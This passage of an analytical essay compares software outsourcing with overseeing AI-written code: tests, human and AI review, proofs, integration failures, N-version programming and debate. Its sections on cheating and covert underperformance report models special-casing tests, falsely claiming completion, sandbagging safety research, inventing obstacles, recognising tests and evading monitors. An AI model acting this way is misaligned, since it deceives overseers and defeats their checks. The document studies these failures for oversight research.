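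Tiwana's routine projects are harder for the sceptics to explain. The software was custom, so earlier customers hadn't tested it, and a client that pays 16 people for most of a year presumably needs the result to work. Yet knowing more about the technical side gave clients no clear benefit. This suggests that firms can buy substantial work without understanding how it is done, provided the vendor has done similar work by similar methods before. But the evidence has the same weakness as the marketplace records, because a client that doesn't understand software may be satisfied with a program that has serious hidden faults.

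Some companies keep investing in research in fields they have completely outsourced, evidently because they think they still need the knowledge. *Does Peripheral Knowledge Complement Control?* (Tiwana and Keil, 2006) discusses this puzzle. One proposed explanation is that the knowledge helps companies control their suppliers.

Both sides of the argument give too little weight to repeated purchases. A restaurant owner who knows nothing about programming can hire someone to fix the booking page, see whether bookings go missing over the next month, and decide whether to hire the same person again. After several jobs, the owner has good evidence about the programmer without having judged any code. This works when faults show up soon and do little harm. But an owner who buys software to protect customers' card details could use it for years before learning that it doesn't work, and by then the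 details may have been stolen.

The same distinction applies to research. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* argues that some safety research is easier to evaluate, especially when experiments or formal methods such as mathematical proof can test it. The talk proposes automating this research first and using the results to help with conceptual research, which is harder to judge. A client could similarly buy a good testing tool and use it to judge later deliveries. But a tool that runs acceptance tests would not have exposed the problems in Vendor E's code, so the tool has to help with the kind of judgement that the later deliveries require.

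Commercial pressure may also produce better ways of checking AI work. *Can we safely automate alignment research* points out that difficulty in evaluating this work also holds back the automation of other research, including work on making AI more capable, so companies have a strong reason to solve the problem. But the article cautions that mistakes in other fields may matter less, and that the solutions could come too late to help safety research.

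## Checking code written by AI

Companies that use coding agents must accept or reject each change an agent proposes, so they make the same decision as an outsourcing client, but many times a day. They can run tests or read the code, as clients do with a vendor's delivery. They can also have another AI system review the change, or ask for a mathematical proof of correctness, which few software clients could ever afford. Most evidence on these checks comes from laboratory tests, open-source projects and work inside single firms, and hardly any comes from outsourcing.

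### Tests and cheating

AI developers sometimes give their models impossible coding tasks, in which the only way to pass the tests is to cheat. For example, one test might expect a basket of goods to cost €10 while another expects the same basket to cost €12. An honest agent would report the contradiction, but a dishonest one might write code that recognises which test is running and returns the price that test expects.

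The 45% cheating rate for Claude Opus 4.7 comes from its system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. The blog post *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* reprints the results for five Claude models, with and without standing instructions not to cheat.

| Model | Tried to cheat | Tried to cheat when told not to |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
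| Opus 4.5 | 45% | 25% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 27.5% |
| Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |

Every figure is a multiple of 2.5%, which would fit 40 attempts per model in each condition. If so, the differences between models in the middle column could easily be chance, but Opus 4.7's fall from 18 cheating attempts to 5 is too large to be chance. The instruction evidently prevented most of the cheating, but Opus 4.7 still cheated in one attempt in eight, which is a lot for a model that has been told not to cheat.

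The 29% for GPT-5.5 comes from OpenAI's system card and measures how often the model falsely claimed to have finished, not how often it tried to cheat. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, ran the test and found lower rates for GPT-5.4 (7%) and GPT-5.3 Codex (10%). GPT-5.5 showed no deception in Apollo's other tests of this kind.

Later models haven't improved steadily. Forkast reports that METR, an independent evaluator, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated before. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less likely than earlier ones to claim falsely that it has finished. But the model is also less honest under pressure, and more often follows instructions to assert something false when it judges the harm to be small.

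Most real jobs are possible, so these rates don't show how often agents cheat on ordinary work. But an honest report matters most when a client has unknowingly written a contradictory specification.

Code that doesn't game its tests can also pass them and still be unacceptable. METR (2026), in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, asked people who maintain open-source programs to judge AI-written repairs that had passed a well-known benchmark's tests. They would have rejected about half, even after METR adjusted for how often maintainers reject good human work. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human contributors, couldn't revise their code in response to comments. The result is therefore better evidence about the tests than about what agents can do with feedback.

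### Human review in a company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers. Those active in early 2025 averaged 21.2 pull requests a month, and by April 2026 the average was 44.3. The researchers attribute roughly a 1.5-fold rise to developers' own use of AI and could not determine how much of the rest AI caused.

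The company's pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them rose by only half. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle, and AI took over much of the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| A review by AI | 19% | 84% |

About half of all pull requests got a person's approval without any comment, both before and after.

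Yet the share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change did not rise. This is some reassurance, but a revert happens only when somebody notices a fault and decides that undoing the change is the best fix. Suppose the online shop releases the code that charges some customers twice. By the time customers complain, other changes may depend on the new code, so a developer adds the missing duplicate check instead of reverting the change. The company's records would then show a bug fix and no revert.

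He et al. estimate that AI use raised bug-fix requests per developer 2.6-fold, more than the 1.8-fold rise in all requests. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, which is weak evidence that the AI-written code didn't cause the extra fixes.

The revert rate also leaves out undiscovered faults and code that is becoming harder to maintain. He and colleagues conclude only that quality didn't suddenly drop. Jørgensen's marketplace records had a similar weakness, since clients could report only the faults they noticed.

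Reviewers were at least as careful with AI-written changes as with others. These changes were about as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge once a person had started reviewing. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, although *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code. The larger problem at this company was the number of changes, which left reviewers with less attention for each one.

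*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found much the same at 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code as they had written on code in early 2024. They wrote 46% as many on code with no sign of AI use. Some of that code was probably AI-assisted too, because the researchers could detect AI use only when it left a trace.

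### Who reviews agents' code in open-source projects

Anyone can propose a change to an open-source program, so its maintainers often judge work from strangers, as clients on freelance marketplaces do. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, though maintainers may have read some without commenting. Agents wrote 72% of the review comments.

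*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 67.5% of the AI-assisted changes it studied came from contributors who owned none of the code they were changing. These contributors got approval faster and with less scrutiny than the project's core members did. For changes made without AI, the pattern was the reverse. Such easy approval is worrying unless these contributors mostly made small, safe changes.

By another measure, review is recovering. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in mid-2025 more than half of agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen close to 14%, the normal level for human-written code. But in 40.1% of cases, the only person who examined the agent's work was the developer who had asked for it. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than human code depends on whether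 that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

In outsourcing terms, this developer is the client, who orders the work and decides whether to accept it. Their review is a real check, but if they forgot about slow banks when writing the request, they will probably forget again when reading the result.

### How developers supervise agents

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers work with agents on their own projects, then had them draw diagrams of how they supervised. The researchers identified seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching, fixing by hand and updating reusable guidance. Developers usually taught the agent after seeing some of its work, whereas in an older model of supervising machines such as autopilots, teaching came before the machine started. An agent can begin from a brief request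 because correcting it later takes little effort. A client with a fixed-price contract can't so easily start with a brief request and correct the work later.

In public discussions, some other developers described trying to reduce review work. They put more effort into the plan, had other agents do some of the supervising, or wrote down the corrections they kept making, so that agents could read them next time.

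Reading the code also misses some of what an agent does. An agent might delete a database or read a file of passwords while producing a good program. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who used agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than others, so awareness alone doesn't seem to make people careful. The sample wasn't representative, and careless respondents may well have described themselves as careful, so the true figure could be higher.

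### AI critics

Recursive reward modelling relies on AI helpers that point out faults to a human judge. OpenAI built such a helper for code, CriticGPT, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*.

To train CriticGPT, contractors planted subtle faults in code that ChatGPT had written and described each fault as if they had found it during a review. AI models then wrote critiques of the altered code, and contractors compared them. A reward model learned to predict the contractors' preferences, and further training made CriticGPT more likely to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Planting the faults made the critiques easier to compare, because a rater who already knows about a fault can easily see whether a critique mentions it.

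The critic reads a request and the code written for it, then comments on specific lines. Its operators can generate many critiques and choose one that raises more problems if they worry more about missed faults, or fewer if they worry more about false alarms.

CriticGPT caught more faults than contractors paid to review code, but it also reported some that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many faults as it did alone, with fewer false alarms. Its training was limited, though, because contractors could plant only faults they could think of, in fairly short pieces of code. The shop's double charge depends on two pieces of code in a very large change, and no line in either is wrong by itself.

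More recent critics have had mixed success, as Elasky and colleagues showed. Companies are already using AI reviewers, although He and colleagues note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate them. At the company that doubled its output, AI was reviewing 84% of pull requests.

### Machine-checked proof

A proof checker is a program that tests each step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. An invalid step fails whether a person or an AI system wrote it, so the client doesn't have to trust the author. Proofs are unusually easy to verify because checking one takes very little time, even if finding it took years.

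Until recently, proofs about software took too much work for almost everyone. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic (2026) reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in a joint project between Anthropic and Theorem. For some libraries, Claude first had to fix faults it had found.

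For one library written for RISC-V chips, the proofs show that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. An ordinary test tries only some of those inputs, so the proofs give a much stronger guarantee. But they don't cover larger inputs or programs that do several things at once, and they don't show that the programs give the right answers.

A proof shows only that a program has the property somebody wrote down. Suppose a client wants a program that sorts a list of names and asks for a proof that the output is always in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement. The client also has to require that the output contain the same names as the input, each the same number of times.

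For the payments code, the engineer could ask for a proof that no order is charged twice. The proof would need a mathematical description of the bank, because whether a customer pays twice depends on what the bank does with a second request. If the bank ignores duplicate requests in the description but not in reality, the proof can be valid while real customers are charged twice. And if the proof's assumptions contradict one another, any claim can be proved from them, including a false one.

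Reading one page of properties and assumptions is still far easier than reading 30,000 lines of code. But the engineer has to read that page carefully, especially if the AI system that wrote the code also wrote the page, because no machine can check that a specification describes what she wants.

### Code that a weaker checker can audit

Most code will never have a full proof, so making ordinary code easier to review might help. Winninger (2026), in *Steerability via constraints*, proposes that automatic tools refuse to run code unless it follows strict rules. For instance, each function must state exactly what kind of data it accepts and returns, and code that only calculates must be separate from code that reads files or sends messages. Any rule that a part of the program must always obey is written at the top of that part. A reviewer can then judge one function without remembering the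 whole program.

Winninger tested this on a program of about 500 lines containing 11 planted faults. Gemma 4 e4b, an AI model small enough to run on a personal computer, reviewed the program one function at a time. It answered a few narrow questions about each function, such as whether the code matched its description. In some runs, it also had a tool for looking up descriptions of other parts of the program.

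| | Ordinary code | Constrained code |
|---|---|---|
| Without the look-up tool | 6 of 11 faults found | 9 of 11 |
| With the look-up tool | 9 of 11 | 10 of 11 |

Most of the gain from the constraints came from catching three faults that broke program-wide rules. Without the tool, the reviewer found all three in the constrained code but none in the ordinary code. But the ordinary version kept those rules in a separate document, so putting them next to the code may have helped more than the strict tools did.

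Winninger calls the experiment preliminary. In an earlier attempt with a single general question, the reviewer found fewer faults in the constrained code (four of eight) than in the ordinary code (five of eight). The test code also had far more faults per line than real software does. In the best condition, the reviewer raised at least one false alarm in 500 lines. At that rate, it would raise at least 60 false alarms in the shop's 30,000 lines, compared with one serious fault.

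The proposal may still work well for the double charge. If "no order is charged twice" were written at the top of the code that sends payment requests, even a weak reviewer would have to check what happens when a request is sent again. However, the constraints could make programs harder for agents to write, and the experiment didn't measure this difficulty.

### What vendors and AI models are rewarded for

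A vendor that knowingly delivers bad code risks a lawsuit, lost orders and a damaged reputation. Banerjee and Duflo found that vendors' reputations were related to the terms they got. These risks discourage vendors from knowingly delivering even faults that the client's test would miss, because a fault may come to light later. An AI model faces these risks only through the company that sells it. The model's behaviour comes largely from training, which rewards whatever passes the check at the time.

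Suppose that 20 of every 100 programs a model writes are faulty, and that the check used in training catches 18 of them. If training removes the kinds of fault that the check catches, two faulty programs in 100 remain, and the same check catches neither. Training also rewarded those two programs, so it may make their faults more common. Bowkis and colleagues make this argument about AI-written safety research, where they expect errors to concentrate among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

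Vendors also learn what their clients check. But a vendor makes a few deliveries a year to clients with different habits, while training can score a model's work against the same check an enormous number of times. Delegation contracts made agents disclose more about their work, but if developers rewarded models for reports that satisfy reviewers, the models could likewise learn to write reassuring ones.

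Bowkis and colleagues add that a model's mistakes may not look like a person's. For example, an agent writing a test of whether another model is scheming might name the file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to that model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to look for it.

In *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, Spinellis compares AI agents with employees and suppliers. Spinellis points out that people have learned to recognise evasion and inexperience in each other, but not evidence fabricated by a machine. A conscientious employee may also hesitate over an absurd instruction or report a concern, and Spinellis thinks an agent often won't do either. To make up for these missing safeguards, Spinellis proposes tests, limits on access and spending, records of what the agent did, and actions that are easy to undo.

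One of Spinellis's examples is Barings Bank, which collapsed in 1995 after a trader, Nick Leeson, hid enormous losses. Leeson controlled both the trading and the office that recorded it. An agent that writes both a program and its tests is in a similar position, even if it isn't trying to hide anything.

### Worse work without saying so

OpenAI staff saw GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research (*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, 2026). OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks. It completed about 16% of the graded items when the tasks were described as research to make AI more capable, and about 10% when they were described as safety research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

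The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some tasks involved things like teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thinks openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right. Spinellis's conscientious employee would have objected, but GPT-6 Astra did worse work and kept quiet, and OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed it.

The poorer work scored lower, which doesn't quite fit the idea that models do whatever passes the check. The gap did grow during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards, but OpenAI couldn't find the exact cause. Developers apparently have to watch for habits they never meant to reward, as well as cheating.

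Vendors can hold back effort too. The German bank's vendors moved good people to other clients, and a client that receives mediocre work can't easily tell whether the job was hard or the vendor wasn't trying. An acceptance test doesn't help much, because work can pass and still fall well short of what the vendor, or the model, could have done.

### Logging, rerunning and sampling

OpenAI could measure the gap because it could give the same model equivalent jobs under different descriptions, and the model wouldn't remember the others. A client can hardly do this with a vendor, because the vendor's programmers would remember the first job and the client would have to pay for both.

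Repeating work is much cheaper with AI. In April 2026, the company that He and colleagues studied spent $856 per developer on Claude Code, and developers averaged 44 pull requests each. That is about $19 per pull request, not counting anyone's time or other AI tools. Jørgensen paid six vendors between $412 and $5,684 each to build the same small system.

Repeated runs can reveal behaviour that a single delivery would probably hide. If a model cheats on a share p of its runs, the chance that n runs include at least one case is

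1 − (1 − p)^n.

Opus 4.7 cheated in 12.5% of runs, so ten runs have a 74% chance of including at least one case of cheating. If a model cheats once in 100 runs, a 95% chance of seeing a case takes about 300 runs. At $19 each, they would cost a little under $6,000, roughly what Jørgensen paid the most expensive vendor for a single system.

This works only if somebody can recognise the cheating and the model behaves in tests as it does in real work. Vendors can put their best developers on a trial job, and a model may recognise that it is in a test. In 22.1% of Apollo's samples, GPT-5.5's written reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected it was being tested, compared with 17.3% and 11.7% for early versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex.

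A company that uses an AI agent can also record every command it runs and every file it opens, while a client rarely sees how a vendor's programmers spend their day. These records include much of the reasoning the model writes down before it acts. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 could rarely control the form of its longer reasoning when told to, which suggests it would also struggle to disguise that reasoning. However, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling its reasoning and at completing side tasks undetected. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

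Without reading any more code herself, the engineer at the online shop could have an AI system rewrite the payments code 20 times and ask another how each version deals with a slow bank. If 18 versions check for duplicate requests and two don't, she knows to look for that check in the version she plans to release. If none of them checks, the comparison won't reveal the omission.

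## Putting the parts together

A client that has checked every module still has to find out whether they work together.

### A 40-step plan at Lucent

Herbsleb and Grinter (1999), in *Splitting the Organization and Integrating the Code*, studied distributed development within one company, Lucent. Sites in Britain and Germany were building a telecommunications product that ran on hardware and software from other Lucent divisions and outside firms. In ten initial interviews, managers and technical leads described integration as a source of trouble, so Herbsleb and Grinter did eight more about it. Integration turned out to be the hardest part of the project.

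The sites had a 40-step integration plan, written interface specifications, procedures for changing code, and design documents. Each site built its own components, much as Parnas would have advised.

The plan assumed that components would be ready in a certain order. But requirements changed, people left and the schedule proved far too optimistic, so developers combined whatever was ready and the plan changed every week. The plan also left out the work of assembling the hardware and software that the product ran on. Someone had to do this before anyone could test the product, and none of the developers knew that hardware and software well.

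The interface specifications showed the order in which components exchanged messages, but left out details such as the type of each message and assumptions about performance. Each team tested its component against simulators that its own developers had written to stand in for the other components. If the British team misunderstood a German component, its simulator would contain the same misunderstanding and the test would pass. The teams would find the conflict only when they connected the real components. Similarly, an AI system that reviews one file using a summary of the others can check the file only against that summary.

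Developers noticed some gaps earlier and resolved them informally, but they seldom wrote down what they had agreed. In one case, they agreed that one component would check all its data before sending it to another. The testers didn't know this, so they fed bad data to the second component and filed a series of pointless bug reports.

Each site also had its own system for tracking changes, which let it work quickly at first. During integration, both sites sometimes fixed the same fault, and the two fixes together usually created new faults. Lucent then moved integration to one site. Developers who travelled there could see the problems but had left behind the tools they needed to fix them.

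About half a dozen British developers eventually spent long periods in Germany, after which the sites resolved problems faster. Herbsleb and Grinter doubt that better plans would have prevented the trouble, because much of it was unforeseeable. They recommend splitting a product across sites only when it is well understood and its plans and interfaces are likely to stay stable. They studied one project and had no single-site version to compare it with.

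### HealthCare.gov

HealthCare.gov, the US government's website for buying health insurance, opened on 1 October 2013. The client was the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the government's main health programmes. CMS bought the work through 60 contracts with 33 companies, according to HHS OIG's *Federal Marketplace*, a review by the US health department's inspector general. CGI Federal built the core system. QSSI built the system for creating accounts and a hub that checked applicants' details against government records.

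No contractor was responsible for integration. An adviser recommended hiring one for the job, but CMS's technical leaders believed the agency was already doing it. HHS OIG (2017), a case study based on interviews with 86 people, found that few at CMS had experience integrating such a large system. The agency had also never made clear what the role involved.

CMS had required end-to-end testing, in which testers follow a whole task (such as creating an account, applying and choosing a plan) through every system. GAO's *Healthcare.gov* (2015) reports that this did not happen before the launch. CMS was still defining requirements in mid-2013, and the software arrived too late. Tests of the separate systems also had weaknesses. Of 33 test plans for the core system and the hub, 25 lacked detailed criteria for passing a test.

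On the first day, 250,000 people used the site at once, five times as many as CMS had expected. It began to fail within two hours, and only six people managed to apply and choose a plan.

The first bottleneck was the account system. QSSI had expected people to look at insurance plans through a separate tool without creating an account, so it had prepared for fewer users. CMS had postponed that tool, and even the finished version would have required an account. The account system could have worked exactly as QSSI expected and still failed on the day. Programmers also couldn't get past it to see worse faults in the core system.

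CMS then hired QSSI as integrator, gathered its own staff and the contractors' staff in one command centre, and assigned work by skill, regardless of employer. During November, the share of time the site was working rose from 43% to 93%. CMS also added computing capacity and brought in outside engineers, so the improvement can't all be credited to the integrator.

The failure had other causes besides poor integration. CMS kept changing its policies, and less than a month before the launch, reviewers found 45 critical and 324 serious errors in the core system's code. HHS OIG considered the lack of clear leadership the most important mistake. CMS had done little about 18 documented warnings, so even a failed end-to-end test might not have stopped the launch.

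### More code but few more releases

If AI makes programming much faster, integration could become a larger share of the remaining work. According to MIT Sloan's article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

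Integration may explain part of the gap. Agents can write many changes in an afternoon, but somebody still has to combine them, test the result and find which change caused any failure. Overloaded reviewers could also explain some of the gap.

The gap doesn't require any of this work to have become harder. Suppose that coding takes 36% of the effort behind a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. The total effort falls to

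0.36/2.8 + 0.64 = 0.77

of what it was, which allows 30% more releases. The other 64% could be integration, review, deciding what to build or waiting for approval, and the two percentages can't separate these.

Some of the gap may also come from how the work was measured. Developers may be making more small changes, or putting more into each release. Integration can't explain why downloads lagged, because users can download a program once it is out. Perhaps people didn't want much of the extra software.

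### The arithmetic of many parts

Suppose that a program has 50 parts, each of which is right with probability 0.98. If their errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are right is

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36.

So a client who would accept any one of these parts should still expect the whole to contain a faulty part almost two-thirds of the time.

Shared causes of error change this result, sometimes for the better. Suppose each part has a 1% chance of a fault of its own, and there is also a 1% chance that an ambiguous specification spoils every part at once. Each part is still right about 98% of the time, but the chance that all 50 are right rises to 0.99 × 0.99^50, or about 0.60. If every error came from the shared cause, that chance would be 0.98. Errors with a shared cause spoil fewer programs, but they spoil every part of those programs.

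When several reviewers check the same work, shared causes of error only do harm. If three reviewers each miss 10% of faults independently, only 0.1% of faults get past all three. But suppose half of the faults each reviewer misses, or 5% of all faults, are ones that none of the three would notice. Then about 5% of faults get past all three, 50 times as many. Each reviewer still misses 10%, so a client can't detect the problem from their individual records.

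These figures don't include faults that arise between parts. Fifty parts form 1,225 pairs. Suppose the two parts rely on each other in 100 of these pairs, and each of those pairs has a 1% chance of a conflict like the one over HealthCare.gov's accounts. The chance of no conflict is then 0.99^100, or about 0.37. With the original independent errors included, the chance that all the parts are right and none of them conflict is 0.13. Better checking of the separate parts could raise that chance to 0.37 at most.

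### Do separately written programs fail separately?

One defence against faulty parts is N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority's answer. Engineers have used two-version designs in an Airbus aircraft and on Swedish railways. The expected gain in reliability depends on the teams making different mistakes.

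*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a 28th version that they had good reason to trust.

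Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99% of tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been about 126 tests with more than one failure.

The table shows what this does to a vote among three versions.

| | Failures per million tests |
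|---|---|
| One version, on average | 700 |
| Majority of three, if failures were independent | about 1 |
| Majority of three, as observed | about 40 |

Voting therefore helped a good deal, but much less than independence would predict.

Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student forgot that the angle formed by three points on a straight line can be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson suggest that students shared these faults because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, or because testing removes individual slips and leaves common misconceptions. They didn't think the specification was to blame.

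Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students objected that the programs were poorly developed and tested, that the task was too small for versions to differ much, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' experiments that reported failure rates. The critics' most recent experiment had not tested independence, and its 64-page specification prescribed much of the design, which left the programmers less room to differ.

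The best answer to the critics was a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities. It used a development method close to the critics' own, one of the critics took part, and it also found that failures weren't independent. However, students wrote small programs in all these experiments. Knight and Leveson concluded only that combining separately written versions of a program may be less reliable than independence predicts, not that it is useless.

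Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming that failures are independent when the required reliability is extremely high. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft standard of at most one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

Cost used to discourage people from writing several versions of a program. Now that AI has made programs cheap, people have begun to experiment with this again, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes. But if one model writes all the versions, they will probably share more errors than the students' programs did. Models from different companies might differ more, though some of the shared errors in the experiment came from students who lived 3,000 miles apart.

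Writing several versions of one part also gives little protection against conflicts between parts, because a gap in the shared specification can affect every version. Knight and Leveson point out that many faults in large systems occur where components connect, and their experiment didn't cover those faults.

### Combining uncertain judgements

Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight schemes can't yet combine judgements that are both uncertain and correlated. They consider the decision to deploy a new AI system, which is much harder than the decision to release software. The developers would first need to estimate the probability that the system is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. The evidence might be a large collection of research papers, many written by the previous AI system.

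Suppose you initially think there is a 50% chance that a new system is scheming. Ten papers each report a result that is three times as likely if the system is honest. If the results are independent, the odds in favour of honesty become 3^10 to 1, so the chance of scheming falls to about one in 59,000.

Now suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. If you still think there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, which would make the papers worthless, the chance of scheming is about 5%. That is roughly 3,000 times the first estimate, even though no paper contains a mistake that a reviewer could have caught.

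Bowkis and colleagues expect such connections to be common because copies of an AI system share their training, human reviewers share biases, and researchers share methods. Some connections are easy to spot, as when two papers use the same technique. Others link a whole group of papers even though no two of them are correlated. The connections can also change suddenly. If a new system learns to influence its own training, every paper based on the assumption that it couldn't becomes unreliable at once.

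The original version of debate avoids this difficulty by treating an argument as a chain of deductions, so that one false step refutes it. In a safety assessment, by contrast, each subtask usually produces a probability, and the overseer has to know how the probabilities depend on one another before combining them. Experts also disagree on some subtasks, such as judging how much an experiment on one model shows about another. Bowkis and colleagues accept that dividing the work still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole.

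Their argument is based on the schemes' design, not on an experiment, and it applies to some schemes more than others. In iterated amplification, the engineer combines the answers herself and could then ask which assumptions they share. But she would have to think to ask, and the copies that answered might not recognise an assumption they had all made.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest that overseers might adapt Bayesian belief networks, the diagrams safety engineers already draw to show how each piece of evidence depends on others. They also suggest that an AI system could replace a large body of research with a few new studies designed to capture its findings. People could check those studies more carefully, and fewer pieces of evidence would mean fewer hidden connections. Having an AI system pick the most important existing papers is less attractive, because the overseer then has to trust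 its choice.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

Correlated evidence is a problem even when every step is sound. Debate can also fail when an argument has a false step, because the opposing debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the error. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020).

Suppose, for example, Alice claims a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She argues that it has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. Bob knows she is wrong, because quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without revealing its factors. But when the judge asks him which half contains a factor, he can only guess. Alice then splits that half in two, and he has to guess again. He would need to guess right about 1,000 times in a row to find a factor.

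Alice doesn't know the factors either, so she can win without being more able than Bob. The judge could run the quick test too here, but most real questions have no such test. Software teams also have trouble finding errors. At Lucent, developers struggled to work out which component had produced an error once it had passed through several others. In Ought's relay, one wrong line survived almost seven hours of work.

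Changing the rules of debate doesn't easily solve this. Alice can win with a false argument if the judge accepts every argument in which Bob can't locate a flaw, but if the judge rejects long arguments whenever Bob says there must be a flaw somewhere, honest debaters lose too. Bob's failure to find a good objection is therefore weaker evidence than the original proposal assumed.

The most developed reply is prover-estimator debate, proposed in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025). Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then says where his estimates are too high or too low, and the debate continues on a disputed claim until it reaches one that a person can judge.

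Suppose Alice's argument has 50 steps, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which one. Bob says each step is 98% likely to be true. Alice can't show that any of these estimates is wrong, because she doesn't know where the flaw is. If the judge treats the steps as independent, the estimates imply only a 36% chance that the whole argument is sound. The judge therefore has good reason to reject it, even though Bob never found the flaw.

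The same arithmetic can make an honest argument fail. If all 50 steps are true but Bob gives each one a 98% chance of being true, Alice has to show that 98% is slightly too low, which may be just as hard. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that true claims have stable arguments, in which small errors in the estimates barely change the conclusion. An argument that needs all 50 steps isn't stable, but one with several separate lines of support might be, provided they don't all depend on one hidden assumption.

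Under this assumption, they prove that an honest debater can win without needing far more computing power than a dishonest one. The proof also assumes that the judge is right about the smallest claims and that training produces debaters who play well. Nobody has shown how many important questions have stable arguments. Irving's 2026 paper with Bowkis still lists combining correlated judgements as an unsolved problem.

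The engineer has a simpler way to expose a flaw that nobody can locate in the payments code. She can connect the whole program to a simulated bank that replies slowly, place an order and see whether the customer pays twice. Like a proof, this test is reliable only if its model of the bank is accurate, and Lucent's teams had inaccurate simulators.

If the test misses the fault, the shop can refund its customers and repair the code. CMS similarly had HealthCare.gov working within two months. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers who wrongly judge a powerful AI system to be safe may not get a second chance, because the system could do catastrophic harm before anyone discovers the mistake.
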